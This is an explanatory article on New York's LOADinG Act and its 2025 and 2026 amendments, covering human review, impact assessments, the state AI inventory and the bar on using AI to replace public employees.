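# New York's LOADinG Act on automated decision systems in government

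## The law signed in December 2024

The Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government Act, or LOADinG Act, is a New York State law about software that state agencies use to make decisions or help staff make them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 21 December 2024. As signed, the act required trained people to oversee such software wherever it affected benefits or rights, and it required agencies to assess each system for accuracy, bias and security and publish the results. It also barred agencies from using the software to displace state workers. The legislature repealed the oversight and assessment rules in February 2025, before they were due to take effect on 21 December 2025.

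Most of the software in question takes the details of an application or a tax return, checks them against fixed rules or patterns learned from past cases, and produces an outcome or a recommendation. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, the Queens Democrat who sponsored the bill and chaired the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee, gave four examples of tasks for which New York agencies already used such software: issuing driver's licences, awarding public benefits, processing applications for low-income housing and reviewing state taxes (quoted in Koprowski, 2024, *Legislators Limit Use of AI in Automatic Renewal of Driver's Licenses*).

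Gonzalez based her case for regulating these uses on failures that others had documented. In October 2024 she and Mario Cilento, president of the New York State AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, published *LOADinG Act will ensure the state uses AI responsibly*, an opinion article in the Times Union, an Albany newspaper. They wrote that 25 states relied on systems from the consulting firm Deloitte to manage Medicaid or other benefits, and that errors had led to benefits being wrongly denied or cancelled and to repairs costing millions of dollars. They also cited COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a criminal defendant will offend again. ProPublica, a news organisation, found it racially biased in 2016, and later research found it no more accurate than an untrained person. The article gave no example of harm caused by a New York agency's own system, so the argument was largely precautionary.

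### From a near-ban to human review

Gonzalez introduced the bill, S.7543, on 5 June 2023. Its first version, the New York State Senate's *Legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act (LOADinG Act)* (2023), would have barred agencies from using automated decision-making in any function related to a public service unless a law specifically authorised the use. The definition covered decisions made "with or without meaningful human review and discretion", so human review would not have exempted a system from the ban. Agencies would have had thirty days to comply.

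The New York State Senate's second print, of January 2024, was narrower. It applied to public assistance benefits and to functions affecting people's rights, safety or welfare, and it left out basic office software. It also expanded the impact assessment and delayed the main rules by a year. It still required specific legal authority for each system, as did the companion bill, A.9430, which Assemblymember Steven Otis introduced in the New York State Assembly on 14 March. By the final print of 3 June, human review had replaced that requirement. An agency no longer needed a statute authorizing each system, provided trained people supervised it. The protections for state workers were also added after the March text.

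Three days later both houses passed the bill. The Senate did so without debate, and its official transcript, *Regular Session* (2024), records 60 votes in favour. *NY S07543*, a page on the bill-tracking site LegiScan, gives the final Senate count as 61 to 0 and the Assembly's as 113 to 34. LegiScan's *NY A09430* lists a Republican, Matthew Slater, among the co-sponsors in the Assembly.

### Which systems and which decisions

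The 2024 act was to add a new Article 4 to the State Technology Law. All of the article's provisions depended on the term "automated decision-making system", which the New York State Senate's final print defined as any software that uses algorithms, computational models or artificial intelligence techniques "to automate, support, or replace human decision-making". Because the definition included "support", it covered a program that merely ranks files for a caseworker to open, even though a person makes the choice. The text also expressly included systems that apply "predefined rules", so software did not have to learn from data to qualify. An old program that rejects every application above a fixed income limit would have met the definition.

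The definition excluded software used primarily for basic processes, such as calculators, spellcheckers, spreadsheets and email, and tools for internal management, such as ordering office supplies or processing payments. The list ended with the qualifier "that do not materially affect" anyone's rights, liberties, benefits, safety or welfare. The sentence is clumsy, but the plural verb suggests that the qualifier applied to the whole list. On that reading, the exclusion did not cover a spreadsheet that determined who received a housing grant.

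The 2024 act defined "state agency" broadly, to include the state's departments, boards, offices, public authorities and individual officers, but not the legislature or the courts. It did not mention cities, counties or school districts. It did cover any entity acting on an agency's behalf, so an agency could not avoid the human review rule by giving the work to a contractor.

Within that field, the duty of human review attached to three kinds of function:

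- delivering a public assistance benefit;
- any function with a material impact on an individual's rights, civil liberties, safety or welfare;
- any function that affects a right under a statute or the constitution.

For these, an agency could use a system only if it was subject to "continued and operational meaningful human review". The 2024 act defined this as review, oversight and control of the automated process by one or more people who understood the system's risks, limitations and workings and were trained to use it. They also needed the authority to change the outcome, including the power to approve, deny or modify any decision the system recommended or made.

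Agencies also could not authorise the purchase of a service or system that relied on automated decision-making for any of these functions unless it was subject to meaningful human review. An agency therefore had to consider who would supervise a product before signing the contract.

The term "public assistance benefit" broadly covered cash assistance, child care, housing, unemployment, transport and education benefits, domestic violence services, and anything else within the state's authority to grant. It excluded "any federal program that is administered by the federal government or the state", which removed some of the largest programmes. One of these was SNAP, the federal food assistance programme, which states administer and which Gonzalez and Cilento named in their article as a use of automation. The 2024 act may still have covered SNAP, because the exception applied only to the term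 "public assistance benefit". The rule on functions with a material impact on a person's welfare had no federal exception, and losing food assistance has such an impact. But the drafting allowed an agency to argue that the legislature had meant to leave federal programmes alone.

### The impact assessment

An agency seeking to use a system in one of these functions also had to carry out an impact assessment, or have someone else carry it out. The 2024 act prescribed the contents in detail:

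- the objectives of the system, and an evaluation of its ability to achieve them;
- an account of its development, with a summary of the algorithms, models and AI tools inside it and the design and training data behind it;
- tests for accuracy, fairness, bias and discrimination, with measures to reduce any differences in outcome between groups;
- tests for cybersecurity weaknesses and privacy risks, for risks to public health or safety, and for reasonably foreseeable misuse;
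- the sensitive and personal data the system needs, how the agency uses and stores that data, and what control users have over it;
- the procedure, "if any", for telling people that the system affects them and what their rights and options are.

The discrimination test covered disability, race, colour, ethnicity, national origin and religion, as well as sex, sexual orientation, gender and gender identity. It also covered family status, biometric information and any lawful source of income. It did not list age, which is an odd omission for a law about benefits.

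At least one of the people responsible for human review had to sign the assessment. The agency had to repeat the assessment at least every two years and before any material change that might alter the system's outcome or effect. At least thirty days before putting the system into use, the agency had to send the assessment to the governor and the leaders of both houses of the legislature.

The statute did not require agencies to get approval before using a system, although Quinlan reported in *New York automation bill would limit state agency use of AI* that they would need it. Once the thirty days had passed, an agency could go ahead whatever the recipients thought. Gonzalez and Cilento acknowledged that the bill "does not require legislative oversight" of the tools, even though its title includes the phrase "legislative oversight".

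Agencies also had to publish each assessment on their websites. They could redact information if disclosure would seriously harm public health or safety, infringe someone's privacy or significantly impair the agency's ability to protect its technology or operations. A separate provision allowed redactions for systems that included technology to detect or investigate fraud, identity theft, security incidents and other illegal activity. In either case, the agency had to publish an explanation of how it decided to redact.

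The strongest provision required an agency to stop using a system, and any information it had produced, if an assessment found that the system "produces discriminatory or biased outcomes". The text set no threshold for how large a disparity had to be and allowed no time for repair. This is hard to reconcile with the instruction, a few lines earlier, to outline ways of reducing differences between groups. An agency that found a small disparity and a workable fix would have had to decide whether the disparity counted as "bias". The severity of the rule gave the agency a reason to decide that it did not, and the agency wrote the assessment itself, with the person supervising the system signing it.

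### Disclosure, dates and enforcement

A separate section required every state agency already using an automated decision-making system, directly or indirectly, to send the legislature a single disclosure describing the system, its vendors, the date its use began, its purpose, and the human decisions and discretion it supported or replaced. The agency also had to report whether anyone had conducted an impact assessment of the system, with dates and a summary of the results. This duty was wider than the one on human review because it was not limited to benefits and rights. It was also less public, because agencies only had to send the disclosure to the legislature.

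The law's disclosure section took effect on signature, with a deadline one year later. The new Article 4, which contains the definitions, the human review rule, the job protections and the impact assessments, was to take effect one year after the bill became law. Both periods ended on 21 December 2025.

The 2024 act set no penalty and did not direct any office to enforce it or to check that agencies had filed their assessments and that their reviewers were trained. It gave people no express right to sue if an unsupervised system turned them down. The main pressure on agencies came from publication of the assessments, which depended on someone outside government reading them and noticing any that were missing.

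### The tax department objection

The most detailed criticism before the signing came from two former deputy commissioners who had run tax enforcement at the state's Department of Taxation and Finance. Williams (2024) interviewed them for *NY AI Regulation Bill May Impede Tax Dept. Operations*. Argi O'Leary, who left in 2021, said the bill's definition would cover the "automated business rules" the department uses to process returns, issue refunds, select taxpayers for audit and collect overdue debts. She was not aware of any AI in the department's work. Bill Comiskey, who left in 2010, called the bill "overkill".

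The department had used such tools for two decades. In 2003 it adopted the Case Identification Selection System, a predictive program for finding tax fraud. The department said that this program, other statistical tools and a specialist fraud team together stopped more than $400 million in incorrect refunds in 2013.

O'Leary was right about the reach of the definition. Business rules are "predefined rules", and choosing a return for audit at least supports a human decision. The exclusion for processing payments covered only internal management, which does not include issuing refunds to the public. The human review and assessment duties applied only where there was also a material impact on someone's rights or welfare, or an effect on a statutory right. Withholding a refund would very likely meet that test, but it is less clear whether selecting a return for audit would, because an audit only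 opens an inquiry. Covering tax screening seems to have been deliberate, because Gonzalez had named the review of state taxes as one of the uses she had in mind. The dispute was therefore over whether tax screening should be covered at all.

O'Leary's second complaint concerned speed. Fraudsters change their methods during the filing season, and the department changes its filters in response. If every new filter needed an assessment and a thirty-day wait, she argued, the department would have to stop processing returns or knowingly pay out on fraudulent ones. Her argument has considerable support in the text, because a filter that catches a new scheme changes the system's outcome, and such a change triggered a fresh assessment. But the thirty days were counted back from "the implementation" of the system, and the department could have argued that adjusting a filter in a system already running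 was not an implementation. The 2024 act had no emergency exception for the department to use if that argument failed. The provision on fraud systems allowed the department to withhold details from the public but did not shorten or waive the wait.

Her third point was that human review would be "unworkable" if a person had to check each output before the agency acted on it. The definition of meaningful human review was ambiguous about this. It required control of "the automated decision-making process", which suggests supervising a system as a whole, but it also required the reviewer to have authority over "the decision under review", which suggests reviewing one case at a time. Comiskey's account of the department suggests that part of its work would have met the requirement on either reading. A program may flag a return and generate a letter asking for more information, but employees have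 the final say on whether to issue a tax assessment, and the taxpayer can rebut it. It is less clear whether refunds that go out automatically would have met the requirement.

Patrick Lyons, legislative director of the Public Employees Federation (PEF), a union with about 56,000 members, replied that the bill was mainly a transparency measure, and that a discriminatory algorithm is easier to fix before an agency starts using it. This is a reasonable argument for assessing new systems, but a weaker one for reassessing an old system each time a fraud filter changes.

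### Signature and chapter amendment

The bill stayed with the legislature for six months after it passed. It reached the governor on 19 December 2024, and she signed it two days later as Chapter 674 of the Laws of 2024, with Approval Memo 97, according to the official history reproduced in BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 7543* (2023). A governor usually has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill once it arrives (City & State, 2024), but the long interval before delivery leaves time to bargain.

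The bargaining often produces a chapter amendment. A New York governor can sign or veto an ordinary bill but cannot rewrite it. If she accepts its aim but objects to some of its terms, she and the legislative leaders can agree on changes. She then signs the bill as passed, and the legislature enacts a second bill to amend it, usually early in the next session. For a few weeks, the statute book contains wording that both sides expect to change. The name "chapter amendment" comes from the chapter number that each signed bill receives.

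In the statement accompanying her approval, Hochul wrote that "changes were necessary", according to a Times Union report carried by PEF (2025). Legislators introduced the companion amending bills, S.822 and A.433, after the 2025 session started. Byte Back's newsletter item *New York LOADinG Act Amended* reported that she signed them into law on 14 February.

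## The amendments of 2025 and 2026

On 26 December 2024, Bloomberg Law's *NY Worker AI Protections to Sunset in 2028 Under Hochul Changes* (2024) reported that Hochul had struck a last-minute deal before signing the 2024 act. Under the deal, the protections for workers would expire in July 2028, and agencies could use a system without first testing whether it might harm civil liberties. Otis filed the bill containing these terms in the Assembly on 8 January 2025. The Senate passed its version on 10 February and the Assembly followed two days later, according to Plural Policy's *S 822* (2025). Hochul signed the bill, which became Chapter 96 of the Laws of 2025.

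### What the 2025 amendment removed

The first section of the 2025 amendment, as printed in the New York State Assembly's *New York Assembly Bill A00433* (2025), repealed the 2024 act's short title and its one-time disclosure to the legislature. Later enactments did not restore the title, so "LOADinG Act" is now a nickname that no provision in force bears.

Agencies had until 21 December 2025 to make the disclosure. The 2025 amendment moved the start of the whole 2024 act to 1 July 2025, and its repeals took effect the same day. The duty to disclose therefore ended almost six months before any agency had to file.

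The second section repealed the requirement for impact assessments and the rules for sending them to the governor and publishing them. The third rewrote the rest of Article 4. It deleted the requirement of meaningful human review for systems that affect benefits or rights, and the matching condition on purchases. It also deleted the broad definition of an automated decision-making system, including the words that had covered software applying "predefined rules". The protections for state workers moved to the Civil Service Law, with some changes.

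According to *New York's LOADinG Act*, a critical study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, the sponsor's memorandum said the amendment was meant to streamline the accountability and transparency rules and cited concerns that parts of the 2024 act were unnecessarily burdensome. Former tax department officials had similarly complained about the thirty-day wait for new fraud filters. An exception for urgent changes would have met that complaint, but the 2025 amendment removed the assessments altogether. It also removed human review, which involved no waiting period.

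### Yearly lists and a public inventory

Two disclosure duties replaced the repealed rules. Section 402 of the State Technology Law, which used to contain the human review requirement, now requires each state agency to list its automated employment decision-making tools on its website by 30 December every year. These are programs that "materially automate or replace" human decisions about employment, such as hiring, pay, promotion, discipline and dismissal. For each tool, the agency must publish a description, the date it began using the tool, a summary of the tool's purpose and use, and any other information the agency considers relevant.

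Unlike the old disclosure to the legislature, the list is public and recurs every year. But it contains much less information, since it covers only employment decisions and agencies need not name vendors or describe the human discretion a tool replaces. The new definition also drops the word "support". An agency whose software ranks job applicants for a recruiter to interview could therefore argue that the recruiter still makes the decision and the software does not belong on the list.

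The second duty concerns AI used on the public. Section 103-e, reproduced in Justia's *Artificial intelligence (AI) inventory* (2025), requires the state's Office of Information Technology Services (ITS) to keep an inventory of state agencies' AI systems. ITS must post it on the state's open data website each 30 December, and agencies must submit their information at least sixty days earlier, by 31 October. ITS decides which details to collect, but they must include each system's purpose and uses. It also sends a copy to the governor and the leaders of both houses.

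ITS may withhold information if disclosing it would endanger the security of the state's technology, or if the Freedom of Information Law allows ITS to withhold it. ITS can demand any information it needs from an agency, but the section sets no penalty for an agency that leaves a system out. Listing a system in the inventory does not oblige the agency to test it or have anyone supervise it.

Both duties began on 1 July 2025, so the first lists and the first inventory were due on 30 December 2025.

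### The definition of an artificial intelligence system

The inventory covers only systems that meet the multi-part definition of "artificial intelligence system" in section 103-e. The same definition also determines the scope of the job protections.

The first clause describes a machine-based system that works towards objectives set by people. Its output can be a prediction, a recommendation or a decision, so a program that only produces a risk score can qualify. The output must influence "real or virtual environments", which excludes very little. The final condition is that the system, when used, may "directly impact the public".

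A second sentence describes how such systems take in data from machines or people, turn it into a model by automated analysis, and use the model to produce options for information or action. For example, a fraud detector trained on past claims compares a new claim with the patterns it has learned. The definition then lists machine learning, large language models (the technology behind chatbots), natural language processing, computer vision and generative AI as examples.

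The exclusions cover "basic calculations", "basic automation" and rule-based systems in which a predefined trigger starts a predetermined action. This reverses the position under the 2024 act. Many of the tax department's automated business rules would now fall outside the law, although its predictive fraud program would probably still be covered. The text has no provision for systems that combine the two. If a fixed rule holds every payment that a learned model scores above a certain level, the better reading is that the law still covers the system, because the rule depends on the model's prediction.

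The phrase "directly impact the public" has a definition of its own, which is broader than the word "directly" suggests. The use of the system must "control, have a material impact on, or meaningfully influence" the outcome of activities that affect the public's safety, welfare or rights. The system need not make the final decision. The examples include:

- assessments or decisions about individuals in law enforcement, housing, employment, finance, education or healthcare;
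- decisions about child welfare or about access to government benefits;
- the functioning of emergency services or critical infrastructure.

The phrase "meaningfully influence" is open to dispute. Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, raised this problem in New York Focus' *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026). She said ranking permit applications, flagging cases for investigation or helping to triage child welfare cases could reasonably count as affecting the public, even if an agency regards the work as routine and internal. Without more guidance, agencies could reach different conclusions about the same kind of tool. The text favours disclosing tools that flag cases, since a flag is an "assessment" of an individual and often decides whose case an official examines. But each agency is the first to judge its own system,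 and one that decides not to report may never have to defend its reasons.

### The return of impact assessments

On 23 April 2025, before the 2025 amendment had taken effect, Gonzalez introduced a bill to restore much of what the legislature had removed. According to LegiScan's *NY S07599* (2025), the Senate passed it by 59 votes to none on 12 June, and the Assembly passed it by 143 to 2 on 16 June. In 2024, 34 Assembly members had voted against the original act. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 as Chapter 711, with Approval Memo 86.

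New York State United Teachers (2025), a union that supported the bill, argued in a memorandum to legislators that governments at all levels were using AI to determine eligibility for benefits and to process records, often without oversight and without the knowledge of the people affected. It said human judgement should take precedence in decisions that could alter someone's life. The union also stated incorrectly that the February law required continued human review of AI systems, when that law had deleted the requirement.

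The 2025 extension put its oversight rules in a new Article 5 of the State Technology Law. The text printed by the New York State Senate (2025) applied them to any "government agency", defined to include the state, counties, cities, towns, villages, school districts, public universities, public authorities and special districts such as fire districts. Unlike the 2024 act, it did not exclude the legislature and the courts.

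Article 5 regulated any "automated decision-making tool", meaning software that automates, supports or replaces human decisions. Employment tools were the main exception, because section 402 already covered them. Each agency had to publish a yearly list of its tools, and to carry out and publish impact assessments on essentially the same terms as in 2024.

This went further than the 2024 act in two ways. It required agencies to assess tools whether or not they affected benefits or rights, and it extended that duty to local government. A village that wanted software to help its clerk prioritise road repairs would have had to send an assessment to the governor and the leaders of both houses thirty days before using it. The requirements did not vary with an agency's size or with how much harm a tool could do.

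The 2025 extension, however, was weaker on human review. The 2024 act had barred agencies from using certain systems without such review, but Article 5 contained no free-standing ban of this kind. Its assessment section referred to tools "permitted under section five hundred two" with "continued and operational meaningful human review", but section 502 only required the list and did not permit or prohibit anything.

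The bill's history suggests how this happened. In the first version the New York State Senate printed, section 502 had the heading "Use of automated decision-making systems", much like the section containing the ban in the 2024 act. By the final version the heading began with "Disclosure", but the cross-reference remained. Article 5 required a person responsible for human review to sign each assessment, which implied that such a person existed. But an agency that ran a tool without human review could have argued that the assessment duty did not apply to it, which would have exempted the tools most in need of scrutiny.

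Article 5 was to take effect on 19 December 2026, one year after signing. The New York State Senate's online copy, *Impact assessments* (2025), published a week after the signing, gives 12 December 2026, which does not match the one-year delay in the bill.

The 2025 extension also revived the one-time disclosure to the legislature and created a second ITS inventory, this one covering state agencies' automated decision-making tools. The inventory's timetable could not have worked, because the section took effect on signature and the first edition was due eleven days later, yet agencies had to submit their information sixty days in advance. The section also took its central definition from Article 5, which was not due to take effect for another year.

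### The second repeal

The agreed changes again followed quickly. Gonzalez introduced S.8831 on 8 January 2026, twenty days after Hochul signed the extension. It became law in February as Chapter 86 of the Laws of 2026, according to the Manhattan Institute.

The first three sections of the 2026 amendment repealed Article 5, the second inventory, and the one-time disclosure (New York State Senate, 2026). The repeals took effect from the same date as the 2025 extension, so the impact assessments never applied to any agency. The current law no longer includes the impact assessments or the human review requirement. The amendment kept the AI inventory under section 103-e and the state agencies' yearly lists of employment tools.

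Section 402-a gives local bodies a lighter duty in place of Article 5. Each "covered entity" must publish a yearly list of its automated employment decision-making tools "to the extent feasible", and the same qualification applies to the details that the list should contain. A covered entity is a county, city, town, village, school district, district corporation, public university or community college, or one of certain regional education bodies.

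The law does not define "feasible" or name anyone to judge what is feasible. A small town with no technical staff might reasonably omit details that its vendor will not supply, but a large city could use the same wording to justify publishing nothing, and residents would have little way to check that claim. CSEA's *Legislative Victory* (2026), a notice from a public employees' union, told members that employers "must disclose" their tools online and did not mention the feasibility qualification. The first lists are due on 30 December 2026.

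The Manhattan Institute quotes the sponsor's memorandum for the 2026 amendment as calling it "a negotiated change to the underlying chapter". This phrase describes the procedure but gives no reason for dropping the assessments a second time. Such bargains are common under Hochul. By the institute's account, she has amended about one in seven of the bills sent to her, roughly twice her predecessor's rate. The public can compare the bill before and after amendment but has little record of the negotiations.

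Gonzalez told New York Focus that Governor Hochul had watered down the transparency provisions that lawmakers originally proposed, and that transparency "has to be a priority" when trust in government is so low. Gonzalez herself sponsored the amendments that removed those provisions, but a sponsor usually has to carry the agreed amendment in exchange for the governor's signature. Her attempt to restore the rules only weeks after losing them is also consistent with her account. The sequence of events supports her claim too, since each round began with the legislature passing a bill that required broad public reporting and ended with narrower reporting after negotiations with the governor.

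### What expires in July 2028

The New York State Senate's web page *Automated Decision-making In Government Agencies* lists all four sections of Article 5 in a revision dated 27 February 2026, with the note "Repealed July 1, 2028". Public.Law, a private legal site, copied the text and the note to its page *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 503* the next day. A reader who sees only the note may conclude that the impact assessments remain law until that date.

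The 2026 amendment repealed Article 5. In the same revision, the table of contents in the New York State Senate's *State Technology Law* ends at Article 4. The contents of Article 1, in the Senate's *Office of Information Technology Services*, also include the AI inventory but omit the second inventory, although a separate page for the second inventory is still online.

The misleading note probably comes from section 17 of the 2026 amendment, which added an expiry date of 1 July 2028 to the whole 2025 extension. Someone updating the website seems to have attached that date to every section the extension had created, including those the 2026 amendment had repealed.

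The disclosure rules now in force last for different periods. The covered entities' duty to disclose ends on 1 July 2028, according to the official note in the New York State Senate's *Disclosure of automated employment decision-making tools used by covered entities*. The job protections in section 80(10) of the Civil Service Law expire on the same day under the 2025 amendment. The Manhattan Institute reads section 17 as also ending the protections for schools and public universities on that date.

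The state agencies' duty to publish lists has no expiry date, and neither does the AI inventory. The New York State Senate's *Disclosure of automated employment decision-making tools used by state agencies* shows two versions of the section's heading, one for use until 1 July 2028 and one for afterwards, but the duty is the same under both. The 2025 amendment applied its expiry clause only to the job protections, and the New York State Senate's *Artificial intelligence (AI) inventory* has a start date but no end date. Unless the legislature acts, state agencies will still have to report after July 2028, but local governments and public universities will not.

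### One fraud tool under four laws

Suppose the state Department of Labor adopts a program trained on past cases of unemployment fraud. The program scores each new claim and sends the highest-scoring claims to an investigator, who decides whether to stop payment. The table shows what each enactment, as signed, would have required.

| Enactment | Human review | Impact assessment | Disclosure of the tool |
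|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 act | Required from 21 December 2025 | Required from 21 December 2025, with publication | One-time report to the legislature if already in use |
| 2025 amendment | Not required | Not required | Entry in the AI inventory |
| 2025 extension | No free-standing requirement | Required from 19 December 2026, with publication | AI inventory, agency list, second inventory and one-time report |
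| 2026 amendment | Not required | Not required | Entry in the AI inventory |

The 2024 act would have covered the program because it supports a human decision related to the delivery of unemployment benefits. Insurance Journal's *New York State Government to Monitor Its AI Use* (2024) gives automated decisions on such benefits as an example of what the act prohibited without human monitoring. The investigator would have met the requirement only if she understood the program's limits, had training in its use and could clear a flagged claim. The public could have read the department's tests for accuracy and bias, although the department could have redacted details that would help fraudsters. Retraining the model in a way that might change its results would have required a new assessment.

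After the 2025 amendment, the act no longer required the investigator. The program would not appear on the department's list of employment tools, because it helps decide who receives benefits and makes no decisions about anyone's job. It belongs in the AI inventory if it "meaningfully influences" the outcome of a claim, and it very likely does, because it determines which claimants face investigation. The inventory entry would publicly describe the program's purpose, but the statute does not require it to include the program's error rate.

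The type of software also matters. If the department replaced the model with a fixed rule that flagged any two claims sharing a bank account, the program would probably fall under the exclusion for rule-based systems, and the department would not have to publish an entry for it. A claimant wrongly flagged by the rule would be no better off than if the model had made the mistake. Both the 2024 act and Article 5 were broad enough to cover either version.

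The 2025 extension would have brought back the published assessment and added the program to a list on the department's website by 30 December 2026. Under the 2026 amendment, the department's only statutory duty to the public is again the inventory entry. ITS separately requires agencies to assess the risks of their AI tools, but through an administrative policy that it can rewrite without the legislature. New York Focus reports that a June 2026 revision removed a provision that would have required certain agencies, including the Department of Labor, to carry out those assessments with ITS.

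None of the four enactments gave the claimant a right to know that a program had flagged the claim. The 2024 act and the 2025 extension came closest by requiring the assessment to describe the procedure, "if any", for notifying people.

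## The bar on using AI to replace public employees

The job protections are the only part of the 2024 act's limits on agencies' use of software still in force. The New York State Senate's January 2024 print of the bill contained nothing about employment. The protections first appeared in the final print, three days before passage. According to the Manhattan Institute, Gonzalez offered the change on the Senate floor.

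In December 2024 the Empire Center, an Albany think tank critical of the law, argued that the unions had used concerns about ethics and accuracy as a pretext for protecting jobs. It quoted a PEF officer who had told lawmakers that October, "We need to protect workers from losing their jobs to AI systems." The remark is weak evidence of a hidden motive, because the officer made it four months after the bill passed and the unions promoted the protections openly.

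### How the protections changed

The bar in the State Senate's final print of the 2024 bill applied to any automated decision-making system, including software that followed fixed rules or only supported a human decision. Unlike the human review rule, it was not limited to systems that affected benefits or rights. It protected contracts, jobs, hours and existing duties in much the same words as the current law. It also barred the transfer of "future duties and functions ordinarily performed by employees". An agency running a new grant programme would probably have had to use people to process the grants, because people ordinarily do that work. The Manhattan Institute found no obvious precedent for such a rule in American public-sector labour law.

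The 2025 amendment deleted the ban on transferring future duties before the ban took effect. It moved the other protections to section 80(10) of the Civil Service Law, where they took effect on 1 July 2025 and will expire in 2028. It also narrowed the protections so that only artificial intelligence systems that may "directly impact the public" trigger them.

Hochul's approval message, quoted in *New law will require state agencies to monitor use of generative AI* (Justin, 2024), presented the changes as ensuring that AI could not affect employees' rights under existing union contracts. The bill she was signing already contained that guarantee. The quoted passage does not mention that the changes removed the ban on transferring future duties.

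The 2025 extension added protections through the Education Law for employees of school districts, the State University of New York (SUNY), the City University of New York (CUNY) and community colleges. PEF, CSEA and New York State United Teachers had described the bill as protecting local government workers too, but in the text the New York State Senate printed, section 80(10) still referred only to employees of the state, its agencies and its public authorities. The new Education Law provisions barred only the transfer of duties performed by state employees, apparently because the drafters had copied the wording from section 80(10). Read literally, they protected a school secretary's job but did not prevent her duties from being transferred.

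The 2026 amendment corrected both problems. In the New York State Senate's text, section 80(10) now lists counties, cities, towns, villages, special districts and school districts, and the Education Law has matching provisions for each type of institution. The amendment took effect from the same date as the 2025 extension, which is why CSEA's *Protecting Local Government Employees from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says local workers' protection began on 19 December 2025, although the text signed that day did not mention them.

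| Enactment | Employees named | Software covered | Transfers of work barred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 act | State agencies and public authorities | Any automated decision-making system | Existing and future duties |
| 2025 amendment | State agencies and public authorities | AI systems that may directly impact the public | Existing duties |
| 2025 extension | Also school districts, SUNY, CUNY and community colleges | AI systems and automated decision-making tools | Existing duties |
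| 2026 amendment | Also counties, cities, towns, villages and special districts | AI systems that may directly impact the public | Existing duties |

The 2025 extension added "automated decision-making tools" to what triggers the bar, which would have brought most fixed-rule software back under it. The 2026 amendment removed those words.

### What section 80(10) forbids

The use of a covered AI system may not "result in" an employee's discharge, displacement or loss of position. A worker who relies on this rule has to show that the loss resulted from the system's use. If an agency adopts a system in March and abolishes ten posts in October, it could attribute the cuts to its budget. The law has no presumption in the worker's favour and does not define "displacement".

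The ban on displacement includes partial displacement, such as a reduction in hours of non-overtime work, wages or employment benefits. An agency therefore cannot keep a clerk on the payroll but cut her week from five days to three because an automated system does the rest of her work. The phrase "non-overtime work" suggests that the legislature did not mean to guarantee overtime.

A separate rule bars the transfer of "existing duties and functions currently performed by employees" to an AI system, even if nobody loses a job or any pay. The law does not specify what date "currently" refers to. The more natural reading is that it refers to the time when the employer introduces the system, because otherwise the rule would protect only the duties that employees had when it was enacted.

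Section 80(10) also protects existing employees' terms of employment, civil service status and bargaining unit membership, as well as existing rights under union contracts and the bargaining relationship between employer and union. An agency could not, for example, move a caseworker out of her bargaining unit because it had adopted an AI system.

It is less clear whether an employer can shrink its workforce by leaving posts empty. Paul's *Protecting CUNY jobs from AI* cites union sources who say public employers could still reduce headcount through attrition. The Manhattan Institute argues that the transfer rule prevents this, because the work cannot move to a machine as people leave. Both are partly right. Section 80(10) does not require an employer to fill a vacancy. But if two of ten clerks retire, the other eight still perform the same duties, and giving the retired clerks' share to an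 AI system would transfer duties that employees currently perform. The employer would be less likely to break the rule if the last person who did a task had left and nobody had taken it over.

The narrower trigger leaves larger gaps. Fixed-rule software can replace staff without breaching section 80(10), and so can an AI system whose work has no meaningful influence on the public, such as one that transcribes internal meetings. According to the Empire Center, the number of state clerical workers fell from about 43,400 in 1988 to about 14,700 in 2023. Much of the technology behind that fall, such as word processing, would not count as AI under the current definition.

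### A drafting assistant and an intake system

Suppose a caseworker in a county benefits office uses an AI assistant to draft letters to applicants. She reads each file, decides the claim and edits the letter. Section 80(10) covers the assistant only if it meaningfully influences the outcome of the claim, which it probably does not do if it just puts her decision into clear prose. An assistant that summarises the file before she decides comes closer to being covered, because an omission could change her mind. The Manhattan Institute accepts that a drafting assistant might fall outside a narrow reading of the definition.

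Even if the law covers the assistant, the county has not necessarily transferred a duty. The caseworker's duty is to decide claims and notify applicants, and she still does both. The phrase "duties and functions" more naturally describes the responsibilities of a post than each step in carrying them out, though one could argue that writing the first draft is itself a duty. The answer would change if a covered assistant saved so much time that the county cut her hours or laid off a colleague.

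Suppose the county buys a system that reads incoming applications, enters the details, identifies missing documents and sends each file to the right team. Six clerks now do this work. The system uses machine learning and can delay a person's access to a benefit, so it very likely meets the definition. It also takes over the clerks' existing duties, so Section 80(10) bars the change, even if the county keeps all six on full pay and moves them to a helpline where applicants badly need them.

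The county could avoid the rule in two ways. It could use an online form that rejects incomplete applications by fixed rules, which would probably count as basic automation. It could also reserve the AI system for a new programme whose applications no clerk has handled, because the law no longer bans transferring future duties.

### The unions' case

The unions accept that AI can be useful and want employees to control how it is introduced into their work. In a letter asking Hochul to sign the 2025 extension, Lyons (2025), PEF's legislative director, wrote that AI would probably be a powerful tool for productivity but needed human oversight, and that existing applications had already made significant errors. Wayne Spence, the union's president, told a summit in June that AI should "augment the work of PEF members, not diminish or replace it" (PEF, 2026). In 2024, Cilento of the AFL-CIO also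 welcomed efficiency, so long as the state respected what its workers contribute.

CSEA put more emphasis on job security, describing the 2025 extension in *This Year in Albany 2025* (2025) as protection against layoffs, terminations and cuts in hours or salary. The Professional Staff Congress, which represents academic and professional staff at CUNY, helped draft the extension's language with New York State United Teachers. Paul reports that in the Congress's survey of about 450 higher education officers, 45 per cent were concerned that they or their colleagues could lose their jobs because of AI, and about 21 per cent said AI tools were already part of their duties. Respondents chose whether to take part, so the results may overstate how common the worry is.

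The transfer rule also partly serves the aim of New York State United Teachers, which wanted people to make life-altering decisions. If a caseworker decides eligibility today, her employer cannot hand that decision to an AI system, though this benefits applicants only incidentally. The rule does not require her to understand any system that advises her, and it does not apply where software already makes the decision.

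Some union accounts overstate what the law now requires. Writing to members in June 2026, the general counsel of CSEA (2026) described human review and regular impact assessments as requirements of the act, although the legislature had repealed both. James Davis, president of the Professional Staff Congress, told Paul that the amended law requires CUNY to report publicly on its uses of AI, but CUNY must list only its automated employment decision-making tools, and only "to the extent feasible". His description of the job protections as "an important new legal tool" is better supported.

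### The productivity objection

The Manhattan Institute contends that the law "prevents AI from performing almost any task currently performed by civil servants". It argues that AI's largest gains in government come from moving routine work such as intake, triage and review from people to machines, which the transfer rule forbids. It adds that the law's undefined terms will make managers overcautious. An agency faces a labour dispute if it misreads them, but no penalty for leaving a useful system unused.

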